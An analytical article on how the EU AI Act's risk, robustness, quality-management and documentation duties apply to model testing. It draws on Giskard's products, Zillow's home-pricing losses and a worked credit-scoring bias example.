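Lauriane Aufrant, a French researcher who works on the standards with StandICT.eu funding, has run outreach to small firms and introductory sessions for new experts. She reports that discussing small firms' needs improved the quality management standard, but that too few of these firms took part. Small firms often fear that there will be too many standards. Aufrant says gaps in the standards can also hurt them, because a startup whose product no standard covers has to prove compliance on its own, probably with expensive legal help.

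## What the Act's duties mean for testing a model

Most of the harmonised standards are unfinished, so a company that wants to prepare now has to work from the text of the law. Giskard summarised that text for job applicants on Welcome to the Jungle, writing that the Act adds "new requirements for conformity assessments, quality management and documentation". Those requirements mostly govern how a company organises and records its tests, while the duty to test comes from Articles 9 and 15.

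### What the law says about tests

The risk management rules in *Article 9*, reproduced in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, require a provider to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market or into service, and earlier in development where appropriate. The tests should help the provider find the best ways to reduce risks, and ensure that the system performs consistently and meets the Act's requirements. The provider must define the metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" in advance. A bank, for example, can't run its scoring model, find that it gets 90% of cases right and then set the pass mark at 90%. The provider must also judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the article gives no figure for that.

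*Article 15* requires a system to maintain accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The provider must state the accuracy metrics and results in the instructions for use, so a bank that buys a scoring tool should receive them. Robustness and cybersecurity need different tests. A robustness test might check what happens when someone mistypes their income, while a cybersecurity test might check whether an applicant can get approved by trying small false changes to the form. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal shortcomings in the provisions on both.

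*Article 17*, on quality management, requires written procedures for tests before, during and after development, including how often to run them. Running excellent tests whenever there is time would not satisfy it. In a sponsored KDnuggets article, *Introduction to Giskard* (2023), Giskard called its software an "AI quality management system". The software can run tests and keep the results, but the system the law requires also covers managers' responsibilities, incident reports and dealings with the authorities.

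A bank that builds its own scoring model meets most of Article 17 by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law. It still has to meet the AI Act's requirements on risk management, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents. This rule doesn't cover a software company that sells the same model to banks, unless the company is itself a financial institution.

The documentation duty is more specific about tests. *Annex IV* requires the technical file to include test logs and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

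The conformity assessment comes last, and for most stand-alone systems it is largely a review of paperwork. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The provider verifies its quality management system, examines the technical file against the Act's requirements, and checks that the development process and the monitoring match the file. None of these steps requires a new test, so a system can pass the assessment with a weak test in its file.

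### Uses, not industries

Giskard also told applicants that the Act would regulate "4 high-risk industries", namely finance, healthcare, public service and infrastructure. This is wrong, because the Act classifies systems mainly by what people use them for. The list leaves out high-risk systems in other industries, such as an AI system that a supermarket uses to rank job applicants, and it includes systems that are not high-risk, such as a bank's chatbot that tells customers when the branch opens.

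Even within banking, Annex III covers only systems that assess the creditworthiness of people, not of companies, and it exempts systems for detecting financial fraud. Many of the fraud-detection models that Giskard's early software tested would therefore not be subject to these duties.

A lender that scores individuals can't avoid having its model classified as high-risk by arguing that the model poses little risk. Under Article 6, which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III* reproduces, a system with a use listed in Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people, and a credit score is a profile of someone's finances.

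### Combessie's advice to companies

Combessie advises testing before release and making testing part of developers' routine. In a launch post on Product Hunt, he blamed inefficient testing for errors that reach production. He proposed running tests in the CI/CD pipeline, the automated checks that run whenever a developer changes the software. He also told Scaleway that a company should not rely on a single performance figure.

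A written rule that the tests run at every change would largely meet Article 17's requirement to specify how often tests are run. The stored results would also help a provider decide whether a change is a "substantial modification", which requires a new conformity assessment under Article 43. But a model can get worse without being changed. If interest rates rise, borrowers who used to repay may start to default, and a pipeline that runs only when a developer changes something won't detect the problem.

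Combessie added that because Giskard develops AI "in an open-source way", its "methods are transparent and auditable". Anyone can read the open-source code and check how a test works. But outsiders still can't see the bank's model, data or results, and the Act doesn't require the bank to publish its technical file. *Testing for Large Language Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some of Giskard's tests for language models used GPT-4, whose workings OpenAI does not disclose. An auditor could read the instructions Giskard gave to GPT-4, but could not fully trace why GPT-4 passed or failed a particular answer.

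Open source also affects Giskard's legal duties. A company that supplies tools for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical help the provider needs to comply. The Act exempts tools offered to the public under a free and open-source licence. Its recitals mention model testing among the services this duty covers, so the duty probably applies to Giskard's paid version but not its free one.

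### What happened at Zillow

Combessie's example of a model that lacked robustness is the one Zillow used to price homes it bought for resale. In Scaleway's account, Zillow put the model "in autopilot mode", lost money, then stopped trading and fired its entire data science team. Zillow's filings support Combessie's figure of more than $500 million in losses, but the claims about autopilot and the data science team look doubtful.

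Zillow Group (2021) announced in November that it had written down its homes by about $304 million in the third quarter, because it had bought them for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, but later said the losses on homes that quarter were lower than expected. The whole home-flipping business lost about $880 million in 2021, according to The Real Deal's *Zillow reports 880m loss on failed home flipping business* (2022).

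Zillow cut about a quarter of its workforce, some 2,000 people, but its announcement does not mention firing the data science team. Zillow Group's *Form 10-K*, the annual report for 2021, still presents data science as a competitive advantage, so Combessie or Scaleway probably exaggerated.

The autopilot claim is also doubtful. Investors suing Zillow allege that the company at first combined the algorithm with the judgement of pricing analysts, but that managers later raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%, or $28,000 on a $400,000 offer, to catch up with competitors. A federal court set out their account in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc* (2024). If it is true, people made the losses worse, and tests of the model alone would not have caught the problem. No court has yet ruled on the allegations, and Law360 gives September 2027 as the trial date. The algorithm did have trouble, though.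 According to Real Estate News (2026), Zillow admitted that it could not accurately forecast price changes in a volatile market.

Zillow's figures support Combessie's warning about single metrics. Its public valuation tool, the Zestimate, had a median error of 2.65% for homes listed for sale and 7.26% for other homes. On a $400,000 home, those errors are about $10,600 and $29,000. Zillow may not have used the Zestimate to set its offers to buy homes, but a company that buys homes before they are listed would need to look at the higher figure.

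Annex III does not list home pricing, so the Act's high-risk duties would not have applied to Zillow's model even in Europe. The example is a good commercial argument for testing, but it has little to do with compliance.

### A credit-scoring model with 1,000 applicants

Suppose a lender tests its scoring model on 1,000 people, 800 from one group and 200 from another (the numbers are invented). The model is right about 740 people in the larger group and 160 in the smaller one. Its accuracy is 90% overall, but 92.5% for the larger group and 80% for the smaller one, so it is more than two and a half times as likely to misjudge someone in the smaller group.

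The result belongs in several parts of the technical file:

| Part of Annex IV | What the lender would record |
|---|---|
| Point 2(g), testing | The test data, the metrics, the gap as a possible discriminatory impact, and the signed test report |
| Point 3, performance | 90% overall, 92.5% and 80% by group |
| Point 4, choice of metrics | Why accuracy is a suitable measure for lending decisions |
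| Point 5, risk management | The possible harm to the smaller group and what the lender did about it |
| Point 9, monitoring | How the lender will track both groups after release |

This lender would struggle with point 4. Accuracy counts all errors equally, so the 40 errors in the smaller group could all be creditworthy people the model rejected, or all people it approved for loans they couldn't repay. These are different harms with different remedies, so the lender should report both error rates for each group.

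The size of the smaller group matters too. With 200 people, a measured accuracy of 80% is compatible with a true accuracy of roughly 74% to 85% (a 95% confidence interval). The Act doesn't define "probabilistic thresholds", but one sensible reading is that a threshold should take this uncertainty into account. If the lender required at least 75% accuracy in every group, the model would pass on the measured figure but fail if the whole range had to lie above 75%. With 20 people in the group and 16 correct predictions, the range would run from about 58% to 92%, and the lender would need more data before it could conclude much.

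A more basic problem with the data is that a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. If the 1,000 test cases are past borrowers, the results are weak evidence about the kinds of people the lender used to turn away, who may be the ones most at risk of unfair treatment. Retraining the model on the borrowers it approved can make this worse, because its earlier rejections shape the data it learns from. Article 15 requires providers to address such feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after release. Good data governance can expose the gap in the records, but no test can show whether the people turned away would have repaid.

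The lender may also lack the data to divide applicants into groups. According to Scaleway's article, Giskard's tools check for bias by age, gender and ethnicity, but the lender could test for ethnic bias only under the Act's exceptional permission to use sensitive data.

Even perfect measurements would not show how large a gap is acceptable. The lender could close the gap by making the model less accurate for the larger group, until it was right 80% of the time for both groups, but this would help nobody. It could also collect better data on the smaller group or send uncertain cases to a loan officer. The law leaves that choice to the provider, which has to explain any trade-off in the file.

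If the lender does rely on loan officers, it has to show that they can oversee the model properly. The test above measures only the model's predictions. An officer who approves whatever the model recommends will repeat all 100 errors. To find out how many errors officers catch, the lender would need a separate trial with them.

After release, the lender has to keep measuring performance under a monitoring plan, which also goes into the technical file. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for these plans by 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties for credit scoring begin.

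### Self-assessment and outside assessment

Because credit scoring falls under self-assessment, the lender in this example would also decide whether its own model had passed. On its sponsorship page on the code-sharing site GitHub, however, Giskard calls independent evaluations "crucial" and says that entities separate from the developer should conduct them. The text is unsigned, so Combessie may not have written it.

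Under Annex VII, the procedure for some biometric systems, a notified body (an outside assessor) can ask the provider for more tests, and must run its own if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. An assessor with those powers could make the lender count wrongful rejections and wrongful approvals separately. Under self-assessment, an outsider might never see the file unless an authority asks for it.

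The case for self-assessment is mainly practical. Outside assessments cost money, and there may not be enough notified bodies to do them. There is also no harmonised standard on bias yet, so one assessor might accept 80% accuracy for the smaller group and another might reject it. Article 43 allows the Commission to require outside assessment for more uses later, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. The Commission will have little evidence on the first point until the duties apply.

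The 2026 amendments clarified that a manufacturer of a regulated product doesn't need an outside assessment merely because the product contains a high-risk AI safety component. But where product law lets manufacturers avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards, they can do so only if they also apply standards, or the Commission's common specifications, that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI system. Neither exists yet for most of those requirements, so manufacturers can't currently avoid an outside assessment this way.

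A company that buys Giskard's software still chooses the data, sets the thresholds and decides what to do about the results, so it doesn't get the independent evaluation that Giskard recommends. Giskard's Phare benchmark, which compares language models from different developers, comes closer to independent evaluation, and the slides *Toward secure trustworthy AI independent benchmarking* present it as a way to meet that need. But a benchmark of a general language model can't show whether a hiring system built on it treats applicants fairly. Giskard also has a commercial interest in recommending independent evaluation, since it could sell evaluations if more companies had to get them from outsiders.

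### From compliance software to the security of AI agents

Giskard used EU money to develop bias detection, a test catalogue and a data generator, which mainly help with testing. According to its report to CORDIS, covering September 2023 to June 2024, the generator also suggests how to improve a model. Giskard was still developing further modules that would use artificial data to reduce bias.

Giskard also planned to extend its tests to time series and computer vision, according to the project description in CORDIS, but the 2024 report lists neither among its main achievements. It also gives no figures for how many defects the tools find or how much time they save. The project was meant to help organisations prepare for the Act, but the listed results include nothing for writing a technical file or carrying out a conformity assessment.

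A testing tool can't make a company fully compliant, as the credit-scoring example shows, but in a post on the Act's compromise text, Giskard (2024) invited readers to look at its software and "get ready to be fully compliant". The recruitment text, from later that year or after, was more careful. It described a "brand-new product", still in development, that would help companies automate compliance.

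By 2026 Giskard was putting security first. In an undated quotation published by Startup To Follow, Combessie describes the company's mission as becoming "the global standard for trust and safety in Generative AI", with continuous testing of AI agents, systems that can carry out actions as well as answer questions. On 30 April 2026 he and a colleague announced Guards, which protects AI agents while they are running, in *Securing AI agents with Europe's first sovereign guardrail platform* (Rivera Campos and Combessie, 2026). The announcement lists two ready-made "compliance packs", one for the AI Act and one for a well-known list of security weaknesses in language-model applications.

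John-Mathews, his co-chief executive, gave an example in Tech.eu's *Meet the French startup fixing the guardrail gap holding enterprise AI back* (2026). An employee asks an agent to delete a draft budget. The request looks harmless, but the employee may not have permission to delete the file, so the guardrail has to check the action as well as the words. Such a check could help a high-risk system meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirement, but it would not fix a scoring model that is right 92.5% of the time for one group and 80% for another.

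An agent that manages budget files is not high-risk under Annex III either, so Giskard can sell Guards to companies that have no high-risk duties. Delaying those duties to December 2027 probably made compliance software harder to sell, though the spread of language models could alone explain the change of focus.
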